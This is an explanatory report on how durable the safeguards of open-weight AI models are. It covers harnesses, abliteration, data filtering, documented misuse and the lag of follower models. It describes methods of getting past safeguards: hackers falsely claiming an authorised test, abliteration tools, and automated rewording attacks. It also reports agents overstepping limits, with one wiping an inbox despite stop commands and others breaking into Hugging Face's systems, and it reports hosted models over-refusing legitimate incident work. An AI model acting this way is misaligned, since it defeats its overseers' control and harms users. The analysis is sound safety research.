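A business can weaken a model's refusals without retraining it. A scientific agent combines a language model with a harness, which is software that gives the model instructions, tools and several steps in which to work. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) put four of OpenAI's models into five such harnesses and sent them 50 requests to make chemical compounds more harmful. They counted a request as successful if any of three attempts produced a harmful answer. The table shows the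 change in success rate, in percentage points, compared with the same model on its own.

| Harness | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrugAgent | +70 | +46 | +18 | 0 |
| Biomni | +22 | +10 | −2 | 0 |
| ChemToolAgent | +18 | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| CACTUS | +2 | +4 | +4 | −2 |
| STELLA | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

GPT-5.2 answered 2% of the requests harmfully on its own and 72% in DrugAgent. The newest model's rate barely changed, which suggests that better training can make refusals hold up inside a harness. But this was true only of blunt requests. When an automated attacker kept rewording its requests in response to the replies, it succeeded 2% of the time against GPT-6 Luna alone and 8% to 30% of the time against the same model in the five harnesses. For GPT-5.5, the success rate was 2% against the model alone and 38% to 60% in the harnesses.

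These are hosted models, so the experiment doesn't show how a downloaded model would behave in the same software. GPT-5.5, one of the four models tested, judged all the answers, and no chemist checked whether they would work. The researchers don't know which part of a harness weakens the refusals. A company that builds an agent therefore can't rely on the model developer's safety tests, and a less careful company may not run its own.

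Organisations also build on one another's modified models. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes this as a supply-chain risk, because a company may download a model that someone else has fine-tuned and use it without repeating the original safety training. Losses of safety at each step could add up without any single company noticing.

### The safety gap

Deliberately removing trained-in refusals from downloadable weights costs little, and according to Casper and colleagues, thousands of models altered for this purpose already circulate. The main concern is then how much a model can do without its refusals. The safety gap is the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards intact and the same model without them.

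Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, measured it for Meta's Llama 3 models, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. For FAR.AI, they defined a model's effective dangerous capability as

$$D = a \times c$$

where $a$ is its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and $c$ is how often it complies with dangerous biology requests. Larger models knew more, and without safeguards they complied with most requests, so the gap widened with size.

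Suppose that safeguards hold compliance at 10% and that removing them raises it to 90%. For a small model that answers 40% of the questions correctly, compliance multiplied by accuracy rises from 0.04 to 0.36, an increase of 0.32. For a larger model that answers 75% correctly, it rises from 0.075 to 0.675, an increase of 0.60. The increase is greater for the larger model even though both models have equally good refusal training.

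The measure overstates small models' abilities, because the questions have four options and a model with no relevant knowledge that complied with every request would still score about 0.25 by guessing. Better refusal training also widens the gap. If the larger model in the example refused every dangerous request, its gap would rise to 0.675, though its stripped version would be no more dangerous than before. The gap shows how much of a model's safety depends on nobody altering it, so a wide gap is not in itself a sign of a careless developer.

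### Keeping hazardous text out of pretraining

Filtering the pretraining data tries to reduce $a$ instead of $c$. A model that never learned something has nothing to reveal when its refusals are gone. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on biology that could help someone make a weapon:

1. They used a language model to compile a list of key terms from about 24,000 documents on hazardous biology.
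2. A simple program searched every document in the training data for those terms. About 92% contained fewer than two and went straight through.
3. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, read the remaining documents and decided which to remove. This took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.
4. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the filtered data, and compared them with one trained on everything.

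In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the program had flagged, including many harmless ones. The filtered models knew much less about the hazardous topics and did as well as the unfiltered model on all the other tests.

The filtered models' ignorance was also hard to reverse. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models protected by the best existing methods. They could still use hazardous information from the prompt or a search tool, so filtering doesn't help much against a person who already has the right documents. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried, alone or together, withstood an attacker who combined several approaches.

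Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computing for ten thousand steps costs less than $100. The estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable training data and knows how to use it. The main protection is therefore the attacker's lack of data and expertise, and the cost of computing adds very little.

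Their own experiment used models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data and compared models of different sizes. Compared with the unfiltered model, the largest filtered model, with 3 billion parameters, was clearly worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins and about as good on other proteins. Most of the loss was in a single family of viruses, so the protection was uneven. Restoring the lost performance cost at most about $80.

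Filtering had a stronger effect on larger models and was harder to reverse in them. If this holds for language models of the size that fast followers now release, filtering will become more valuable as models grow, whereas refusal training leaves a wider safety gap. The largest model in the protein experiment was much smaller than those, so the result is only a reason to test larger models.

Filtering doesn't always work. OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's pretraining data, but Casper and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found this filtering ineffective. They suspect that the details of the filtering matter. Developers rarely disclose how much text they removed or how much computing they used to find it, so other developers can't easily learn from the failure.

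### Safety data throughout pretraining

Developers can also rewrite dangerous text instead of deleting it. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) compared six versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose developers had added safety measures to pretraining one at a time. The measures included removing unsafe text, rephrasing it as educational material, labelling it as harmful, and adding conversations in which the assistant refuses. The researchers then used a standard method to suppress refusals in each version.

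The version that combined all these measures kept nearly all of its refusals. The version with only filtering and rephrasing refused the most harmful requests at first but then lost many of those refusals. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that training a model only to refuse is also fragile, but none of the six versions relied on refusal training alone. Their evidence for this conclusion comes from ordinary open-weight models and is mixed, since Meta's Llama 3.3 lost many refusals and Alibaba's Qwen3 lost none. They tested each model on only 50 harmful prompts and with one method of removing refusals, so the combined version might fail against another method.

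### Why filtering suits biology better than cyber

Hazardous biology is a fairly separate body of knowledge, with its own vocabulary and specialist documents, and a general assistant loses little without it. Casper and colleagues report that filtering training data works for whole scientific domains, but not for some narrower scientific topics or for habits such as toxicity or a willingness to comply.

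Harmful knowledge is much harder to separate from useful knowledge in computer security. Knowing how software fails helps people both repair it and attack it, and much of that knowledge comes from ordinary programming. A filter strict enough to stop a model from writing exploits would probably make it worse at writing code, which is one of the main things customers pay for. The information an attacker needs is also often in the model's input. In CAISI's exploit tests, GLM-5.2 received the flawed program and the patch that fixes it, so a filter would have had to remove the model's ability to read code rather than a set of facts.

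Not all developers filter pretraining data for hazards, even where it works. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing adult content and personal data before pretraining, but leaves tailored filters for individual harms to future work. Its other safety work takes place in later stages of training. Like refusal training, filtering out hazardous biology data does not improve a model's benchmark scores, and developers may discover a filtering mistake only after an expensive training run.

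### Which safeguards last, and against whom

A careless user runs the model without trying to change it. A downstream business trains the model on its own data or builds it into a product. A determined attacker wants to remove the safeguard. The table roughly ranks the safeguards by durability, based mainly on how well they hold up against businesses and attackers.

| Safeguard | Careless user | Downstream business | Determined attacker |
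|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology filtered out of pretraining | Lasts | Lasts unless the business's own data or search tools supply the knowledge | Slows an attacker who lacks data and expertise |
| Several safety measures combined in pretraining | Lasts | Probably lasts fairly well, but untested | Withstood one method in a small test |
| Caution with tools | Lasts | Mostly survived helpfulness training | Easy to remove, but seldom worth removing |
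| Refusal training with thousands of examples | Lasts | About half survived harmless training; some agent software weakens it | Fails cheaply |
| Refusal training with about 1,000 examples | Lasts | Little or none survived | Fails cheaply |
| Separate guard model | Lasts if the user runs it | Lasts if the business keeps it | Fails at once |
| Optional safety prompt | Often missing | Depends on the business | Fails at once |

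The order would be different for a business that takes some care. Training the main model doesn't damage a separate guard model, and a company with customers to protect has a reason to keep the guard running. A guard could therefore be more dependable than the main model's refusals, which the company may accidentally weaken through training.

Almost any behavior trained into the weights lasts when users are careless, so the quality of the safety training matters more than its durability. For example, a model that refuses 74% of harmless requests with sensitive wording will keep doing so until its users switch to another model.

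Only the first two rows offer much protection against attackers, and most less careful developers can't adopt them because both require control over pretraining, the most expensive stage. A company that builds on someone else's weights can add refusals, a guard or a prompt in a few days, but it can't remove what the model learned in pretraining. It can only choose a model whose developer filtered the data before training.

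## Which harms change when downloadable models are used

Experiments can measure how long a safeguard lasts, but not how many people run models without one. Companies that host their models can check how people use them. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". It could do this partly because Claude runs on its own system. For downloaded models, researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as download counts, published software, forum posts and files that attackers leave behind.

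This evidence suggests that copying refusal training reduces everyday harm much more than catastrophic risk. Refusals affect people who run a model unmodified, while people who plan serious harm can remove the refusals, lie to the model or use a different one.

| Who uses the model | Do default refusals bind? | Main harms | Data on real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users of an unmodified model | Yes | Self-harm advice, harassment, impulsive misuse | Topics of requests on one hosting platform, nothing on home computers |
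| Businesses that build on it | Partly | Bad advice to customers, misuse by customers | Download shares of fine-tuned models, public applications |
| Hobbyists who seek modified versions | No | Sexual content, some fraud and hacking | Counts of modified models and of software that uses them |
| Determined attackers | Barely | Computer intrusion, abuse material, possibly weapons | Investigations by security companies, reports to hotlines |

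### People who run the model as it comes

Someone who downloads an official release gets whatever refusals the developer trained into it. Some of these users are in distress, and others want to harass an ex-partner or see what the model will say. Few have planned anything, so a refusal or a suggestion to seek help may be enough to prevent harm. Benchmarks of blunt requests are a fairly good guide to harm among these users, so the wide gaps between small models in Al Hasan and Biswas's audit probably reflect real differences in harm.

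The largest set of usage data comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of models. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed over 100 trillion tokens of its traffic (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). By late 2025, open-weight models handled about a third of the traffic. Roleplay made up about 52% of open-weight models' tokens, and programming 15–20%. Roleplay's share of conversations is probably higher, because a programming request often includes 20,000 tokens of code.

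Harassment, sexual content or talk of self-harm can develop gradually in roleplay. But the roleplay category combines fantasy games, interactive fiction and adult content, and the researchers never saw any text. A Google classifier labelled about 0.25% of requests, using at most the first 1,000 characters of each prompt. The researchers therefore couldn't tell how many conversations were harmful or how often models refused. The data also exclude models that people run themselves, which tend to be small.

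Aubakirova and colleagues, who work at OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, suggest that people choose open models for roleplay partly because those models have fewer content filters. If so, a developer that adds strict refusals may lose some of these users to a model that has none. Refusals that block only clearly harmful requests would then prevent more harm than stricter ones.

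No comparable record of injuries exists. The NPR report *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WXXI News) mentions that parents have accused chatbots of encouraging their children to harm themselves. If a child uses a downloaded model, the only copy of the conversation may be on the child's computer.

### Businesses that build on a model

Businesses commonly train downloadable models further. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) estimates that fine-tuned models received 21% of downloads from Hugging Face, and models with continued pretraining another 16%. About 7% went to models that had been modified at least twice. These figures cover more than chat models, and they miss companies that train a model on their own documents and never upload the result. Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, so the refusals the original developer trained into a model only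 partly constrain these businesses, though a business with a reputation to protect has reasons to repair them.

Other businesses make money from models that rarely refuse requests. Venice.ai offers mainstream models beside "uncensored" ones. It paid the creator of Dolphin, a popular family of uncensored models, to make a version of a Mistral model that reportedly refuses 2.2% of requests. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 188 web applications in seven directories of AI tools, and 52 of the applications ran on uncensored models. One of these, Muah.AI, reportedly had over 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month.

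Licences don't stop such businesses either. At least a quarter of the uncensored models behind the applications were running in breach of their licence terms. Published safety techniques can help a company that wants a safe product but whose model has lost some of its refusals by accident. They don't protect the customers of a company that wants no refusals.

### Hobbyists and the number of modified models

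Hobbyists who want a model without refusals can usually download one that someone else has modified, often by abliteration, which suppresses the internal pattern that goes with refusing. NPR reported that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, compared with about 600 in 2024. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann wrote Heretic, a program that automates abliteration. In *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a Financial Times report in The Irish Times, he said people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, with 13 million downloads.

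10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) offers a more systematic count. The researchers searched Hugging Face for uploads from January 2024 to early March 2026 and had GPT-5 sort the results. These counts are hard to compare because each covers something different:

| Source | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| WXXI News | Abliterated models on Hugging Face | Over 6,000 |
| CBS News | Hugging Face results for the word "abliterated" | Over 8,000 |
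| The Irish Times | Models made with Heretic, by its creator's count | Over 3,500 |
| 10a Labs | Models whose makers deliberately removed safeguards | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | Compressed copies of such models | 8,164 |
| Lin and colleagues | Models without safeguards, including some that never had any | 11,598 |

Many listings are copies. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 compressed copies for each original. If NPR's 6,000 listings contained the same mix, they would include only about 1,800 distinct models. Even 6,000 is small compared with the roughly 2 million models on Hugging Face that *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) describes, but many of those models are unrelated to chat, so the comparison is weak evidence about use.

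Download counts don't show how many people use a model. *The ATOM Report* (2026) measures adoption mainly by Hugging Face's cumulative download counts, but adds usage data because downloads don't capture which models people actually use. One person may download several compressed versions to find one that fits on a laptop, and a company's test system that fetches a model 20 times a day would add 600 downloads in a month. Counts can also understate use, since a single download can supply a chatbot with thousands of users, and Hugging Face doesn't count copies on other sites. Weidmann's 13 million downloads work out to about 3,700 per model, but nobody has independently checked the total, and a few popular models could account for most of it.

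The most-downloaded model on Lin and colleagues' list was Mistral-7B-v0.1, with over 19 million downloads, more than Weidmann claims for all Heretic models combined. Mistral released this pretrained model without safeguards, so Lin and colleagues' definition was broad enough to include models that never had any to remove.

Software that uses the models gives a better idea of what people use them for. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37% and cybersecurity tools 16%. The researchers classified 411 of the applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, and the rest as ambiguous. But a language model did the sorting without any human check. The applications had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's version of bookmarks) in total, or seven each on average, so most of them probably had few users.

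Better refusal training by the original developer doesn't stop hobbyists from modifying a model to remove its refusals. Western developers' models account for 57% of the modified ones, and about half of those come from Meta's Llama family, even though Meta put far more effort into safety than many rivals did. Hobbyists tend to choose models that are popular and run on ordinary hardware. Some refusals survive the modification. An earlier survey by Sokhansanj, which 10a Labs cites, found that uncensored models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests.

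### Child sexual abuse material

The clearest documented harm from modified open models involves images. Offenders fine-tune image generators on abuse material, using software with a graphical interface on their own computers, and sometimes produce new images of a particular victim. "Nudifying" applications, which make fake nude pictures from ordinary photographs, also use open models.

Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, report that the American National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received more than 440,000 reports involving AI-generated material in the first half of 2025, compared with 7,000 in 2023–2024. This 63-fold increase probably reflects changes in who reports and what they report, as well as more abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, recorded a 400% rise since 2024, a fivefold increase. Neither figure separates images made with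 open models from those made with hosted services.

Copying the leading laboratories' refusal training would do little about this, because the offenders retrain the models themselves. Cleaning the training data might help more, but image generators can combine things they learned separately. Kale and colleagues trained one on pictures of blonde people and pictures of people in glasses, but none showing both, and it could still produce blonde people in glasses. Removing abuse images may therefore not be enough if a model has learned from adult material and ordinary pictures of children.

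The usual ways of sharing a safety technique also work badly here. Developers can't pass around examples, and in the United States it is illegal to generate such material even to test a model. Some developers test substitute concepts, and others don't test at all. Sites that host models generally ban those made for this purpose but enforce the ban unevenly.

### Hackers with time and skill

State-linked hackers have used open models. TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company, obtained scripts and logs from groups linked to the Chinese government. According to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, one group wrote exploits with DeepSeek and another used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains. TeamT5 says that state-linked groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI for routine work. Other changes could have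 contributed, and the company couldn't always identify which model the groups used.

These hackers may not have downloaded any models. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined one attacker's tools and found that they used hosted models: DeepSeek through its official service, GPT-5.4 and Claude through intermediaries, and several other Chinese models through Alibaba's cloud. Large models are expensive to run, and TeamT5 had recorded no incident with Kimi K3, which it thinks costs hackers too much. Most of this evidence comes from attackers' own files, which could also have revealed local models, but it covers only attackers careless enough to leave their files where someone could find them.

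The attack on Taiwan's government in July 2026 is similar. The Israeli security company Dream found an archive of 1,395 files from the campaign, which lasted about four days. Tom's Hardware reports that up to eight agents worked at once, mapping 21 government systems, compromising at least 85 accounts and taking more than 2,500 personnel records. Dream did not name the victim or firmly attribute the attack, but SC Media's *Taiwan confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on government systems* reports that Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed an AI-assisted attack. The ministry said the agencies had handled it, according to CNA's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026).

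The hackers used Hermes and OpenClaw, two free, open-source programs that turn a language model into an agent. Neither program is an open-weight model, and Dream couldn't tell which model the hackers used with them. CyberScoop reports that the attack still needed significant human work, although headlines called it autonomous.

The hackers got past the model's safeguards by telling it that the intrusion was an authorised security test. That suggests the model still had its refusals, since the hackers would not have needed an excuse otherwise. Another group told Claude a similar story while moving through a Taiwanese technology company's systems. Neither group needed to change any model weights.

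Safeguards seem to influence which model hackers choose. TeamT5's chief analyst, Charles Li, says that DeepSeek is popular because it is fairly powerful and has very low barriers, while Western models are highly sought-after but their safeguards take much more effort to bypass. If DeepSeek copied the leading developers' protections, hackers would have to work harder or switch to another model. The benefit would be modest while other models remain easy to use, and much of it would have to come from filters and account checks on DeepSeek's own service, which don't apply to downloaded copies of the model.

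### How much a model helps a novice in biology

Fears of catastrophe centre on biology, where a model might help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. The best direct evidence comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a Massachusetts laboratory. Half could use only the internet. The rest could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers turned off. Nobody taught the participants techniques, and they had to work out which materials they needed.

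The main measure was whether a participant completed three tasks that model the production of a virus, and very few did. The tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus commonly used to carry genes.

| Share completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption before the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
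| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The trial had so few successes that it couldn't distinguish a small effect from a fairly large one. Even if the models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. After seeing the low completion rates, Hong and colleagues chose a statistical model that pooled all the tasks. For the three-task sequence, it estimated that access to AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.32, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Since 6.6% succeeded with the internet alone, this implies a success rate of about 9% with AI, though anything from 5% to 16% would fit the interval.

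The models helped more with some of the intermediate work. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the group got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

The trial didn't compare a model that refuses with one that doesn't, so it gives only a rough limit on the value of refusal training for people like the participants. If AI raises the chance of success from 6.6% to 9%, refusals that always worked would prevent about two successes for every hundred people who tried. At the top of the interval, they would prevent about nine. Even two would matter a great deal if one success could start an epidemic.

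But refusals would have to stop someone prepared to spend eight weeks in a laboratory, and such a person can find a model modified not to refuse in minutes. Refusals prevent little harm if AI provides little help, and the more help it provides, the more reason a determined person has to get around them. Filtering biology out of the pretraining data is more promising because downloaders can't undo it as easily.

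The trial probably made success easier than it would be in reality, because participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the tasks were separate and partly simplified. However, it used models from mid-2025 and included no trained biologists, who might benefit much more from a model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as an estimate of the worst case.

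### Does making misuse harder help?

Refusals that people can remove might still prevent some harm by making misuse take more effort. Many people who would misuse a model if it were easy won't go looking for a modified one, and some don't know that such models exist.

The spread of the modified models gives some support for this. Until Heretic came out in November 2025, removing refusals took some knowledge of how models work inside. Heretic reduced the job to a single command, and the number of new uncensored originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338. The number of applications began to climb earlier, in mid-2025, at about the time when Ollama, which downloads and runs models with one command, became a convenient way to get models. Ollama appears in the instructions of 43% of the applications. At each step, more people took part once it became easier. Other things were also changing,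 including the quality of the models, so the timing is only suggestive.

Only one person has to remove a downloadable model's safeguards, because most other people can then find and download the modified version. Weidmann says that he removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Deleting the original upload of a modified model doesn't help much. Hugging Face no longer carries the account of Triangle104, one of the largest redistributors, but copies of models it had released remain elsewhere.

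Friction also works unevenly. If group $i$ has $n_i$ people who would each cause harm $h_i$, and friction stops a share $f_i$ of them, then

$$\text{harm prevented} = \sum_i n_i \times h_i \times f_i$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people would misuse a model on impulse and do one unit of harm each, while 10 people with serious plans would do 1,000 units each. Each group would cause 10,000 units of harm. If having to find a modified model stops 60% of the impulsive people and 2% of the planners, it prevents 6,000 units of harm from the impulsive people and 200 from the planners. If modified models become so convenient that only 20% of the impulsive people give up, the harm prevented in that group drops to 2,000 units.

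On this evidence, the friction argument is sound for everyday harm but weak for catastrophe, and it is getting weaker as the tools improve. Weidmann is working to keep Heretic available if hosting sites remove abliterated models, because he thinks that if only the powerful had unrestricted AI, it would entrench their power.

Hosting sites could make models without refusals somewhat harder to get. Three accounts produced 52% of the compressed copies that 10a Labs found, so acting against a few accounts would affect far more copies than pursuing the more than a thousand people who remove refusals. It would also affect legitimate users, since cybersecurity researchers use these models and the police may use them to simulate terrorist attacks.

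### Accidents

An agent can also do damage that nobody wanted. OpenClaw, the program that the hackers used in Taiwan, once wiped the inbox of Meta's director of AI alignment despite repeated commands to stop, according to Tom's Hardware. Training an agent to check before doing something irreversible protects the person running it, as does training it to resist hijacking. Someone who strips a model's refusals for roleplay still doesn't want it to delete their email. GLM-5.2 did well in CAISI's hijacking tests, which suggests that followers can provide at least some of this protection.

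People in all four groups therefore have a reason to keep such safeguards. Even hackers benefit, because defenders would find it harder to mislead a hijack-resistant agent with planted instructions. Nobody seems to have counted accidents with downloaded models, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

The same reasoning could apply to much larger accidents if agents become capable of causing them. Publishing methods that keep agents within their instructions could then reduce catastrophic risk, because even careless developers and their customers would want agents that do what they are told. But the leading laboratories have to develop such methods before others can copy them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, which suggests that reliable methods for controlling very capable agents aren't yet available to copy.

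### Defenders and the case for open weights

Hugging Face's response to that break-in shows the value of models with few refusals. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from records of more than 17,000 events. It started with leading hosted models, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2 on its own servers and finished in hours work that would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept stolen passwords and attack data from leaving its systems.

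GLM-5.2 was probably useful partly because it readily does exploit work, as CAISI's tests had also found. Stricter refusals might have blocked Hugging Face too. The company nevertheless says its experience is no argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advises other organisations to choose and vet a capable model they can run themselves before they need it.

A week after that disclosure, a group of technology companies, led by Nvidia and Microsoft according to Fortune (2026), published a letter urging American policymakers to support open-weight models. By early August 235 companies had signed, including OpenAI, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*. In the text published by Microsoft (2026), the companies said open weights let start-ups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training their own. They accepted that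 open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but opposed a ban and argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use.

Anthropic didn't sign. A few days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that he doubted open weights would make safeguards easier to develop, and thought they were at least as likely to make them harder to develop. Both sides have money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model and Anthropic sells access to models that can't be downloaded.

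Hugging Face's case supports the companies' point about defence, though it is a single incident and the attacker's model wasn't open. It also suggests that strict cyber refusals could hinder defenders more than attackers if open-weight developers adopted them. Both could get around the refusals by downloading a modified version of the model. But a company dealing with a break-in may hesitate to install a model from an anonymous uploader on the servers it is trying to secure, while an attacker would risk much less by using one.

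## How much usefulness the same techniques spread

Training that makes a model better behaved usually makes it more useful too, which attracts more users. In the worked example of a less careful developer, a 29% rise in use offset the entire reduction in harm from publication, provided the developer could get the usefulness without the safeguard. Nobody has measured the real rise in use. Researchers have measured how much the later stages of training improve a model and how far followers trail the leaders, which gives a rough idea of the harm that spreading this usefulness could cause.

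### What RLHF added to GPT-3

OpenAI first applied RLHF to GPT-3 in 2022, producing InstructGPT. Its labellers preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. That fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples, so a skilled user could already get part of the benefit without any new training.

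The method also took little computing. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that does a million billion calculations a second. Training the model to imitate good answers took 4.9 and reinforcement learning took 60, together less than 2% of the pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was better value than training a bigger model. Any company with a pretrained model could follow that advice to improve its product, even if it didn't care about safety.

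The small model was better than the large one at giving people what they had asked for, though it didn't know more. RLHF at first made the model worse on some standard tests, such as reading comprehension, and the researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the last stage. They called such losses an "alignment tax", another name for the safety tax, and presented RLHF as a method that keeps it low.

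The safety gains were smaller. InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text (21% against 41%). It also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful. Without that instruction the two models were about equally toxic, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. RLHF had made the model better at following both kinds of instruction. In the calculation, each harmful request the model completes may therefore do more damage, in addition to any rise in use.

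Christiano and Habryka disagreed about how much of this improvement came from reinforcement learning rather than imitation. OpenAI's labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of its imitation-trained baseline about 73% of the time. That is a substantial gain, but it reflects which answers the labellers liked, and a company might have closed some of the gap by imitating more or better examples.

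### What later training adds

Few public experiments since then isolate the effect of post-training, meaning everything a developer does after pretraining. Two versions of DeepSeek's R1 come close to one. DeepSeek built both on the same pretrained model, V3, and put more computing into the later stages for the version it released in May 2025, known as R1-0528. CAISI ran both through the same tests and got these scores, in per cent:

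| Test | R1, January 2025 | R1-0528, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, general knowledge | 87.5 | 89.0 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 72.6 | 81.3 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 58.3 | 73.3 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, repairing real software | 25.4 | 44.6 |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 16.7 | 35.5 |

Scores for general knowledge hardly changed, while those for software repair and hacking each rose by about 19 points. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models in CAISI's safeguard tests, though a common jailbreak still worked on it nearly every time. A developer can evidently make a model slightly more secure and much better at hacking in the same four months. But the extra training was probably mostly reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, a method that owes less to safety research than RLHF does.

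Open recipes have also produced large gains with relatively little training. Hugging Face's Zephyr beat a Llama model ten times its size on a test of ordinary chat after a few hours of training. Olmo 3, whose makers publish their data and code as well as the weights, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth as much training text, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Olmo 3's makers combined distillation with other methods, so the sixfold saving is an upper limit on what any one method contributed.

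### How close the followers are

On a benchmark called WeirdML, Meta's Llama 3 405B matched GPT-4 more than a year after GPT-4 came out, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* DeepSeek's R1 came out only four months after o1-preview, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length, although it didn't fully catch up.

More recent estimates of the lag differ by a factor of three. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and measures how long ago the leaders had a follower's current score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) does much the same with an index from the company Artificial Analysis. UK AISI looked only at cyber skills, and CAISI combined tests from five domains, two of them with non-public questions.

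| Source | Followers | Period | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models | To October 2025 | 3 on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models | January to May 2026 | 4 on average |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models, open or closed | Since 2023 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 3.4 |
| UK AISI | Open-weight models, cyber only | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 |
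| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, cyber only | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | About 8 |

The choice of tests explains a lot of the disagreement. V4-Pro was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old, on the benchmarks DeepSeek selected for its own report, but on CAISI's tests it was about level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. On GPQA, a public benchmark, V4-Pro scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a private benchmark CAISI built that tests rewriting software tools in another programming language, V4-Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Developers can train on questions like the public ones, even by accident, so private tests are probably the better guide. CAISI also chose its benchmarks before it saw the results.

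CAISI turned the separate scores into one number with a method from school examinations. If model $i$ has ability $\theta_i$ and task $j$ has difficulty $\delta_j$, the chance that the model solves the task is

$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. On CAISI's scale, 200 points multiply the odds of success by about three. V4-Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about three times in four and GPT-5.5 about 93% of the time. Eight months sounds like a short delay, but on tasks of this kind the newest model almost never fails and the follower fails every other time.

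A lag in months can fail to reflect a jump by the leaders. When a leader's score jumps, the gap in points widens immediately, but the time since the leaders were at the follower's level doesn't change. Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points alongside its four-month lag. That is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI more than eight months. yaroslavvb's 3.4-month figure has the same limitation, since GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was already well ahead of both.

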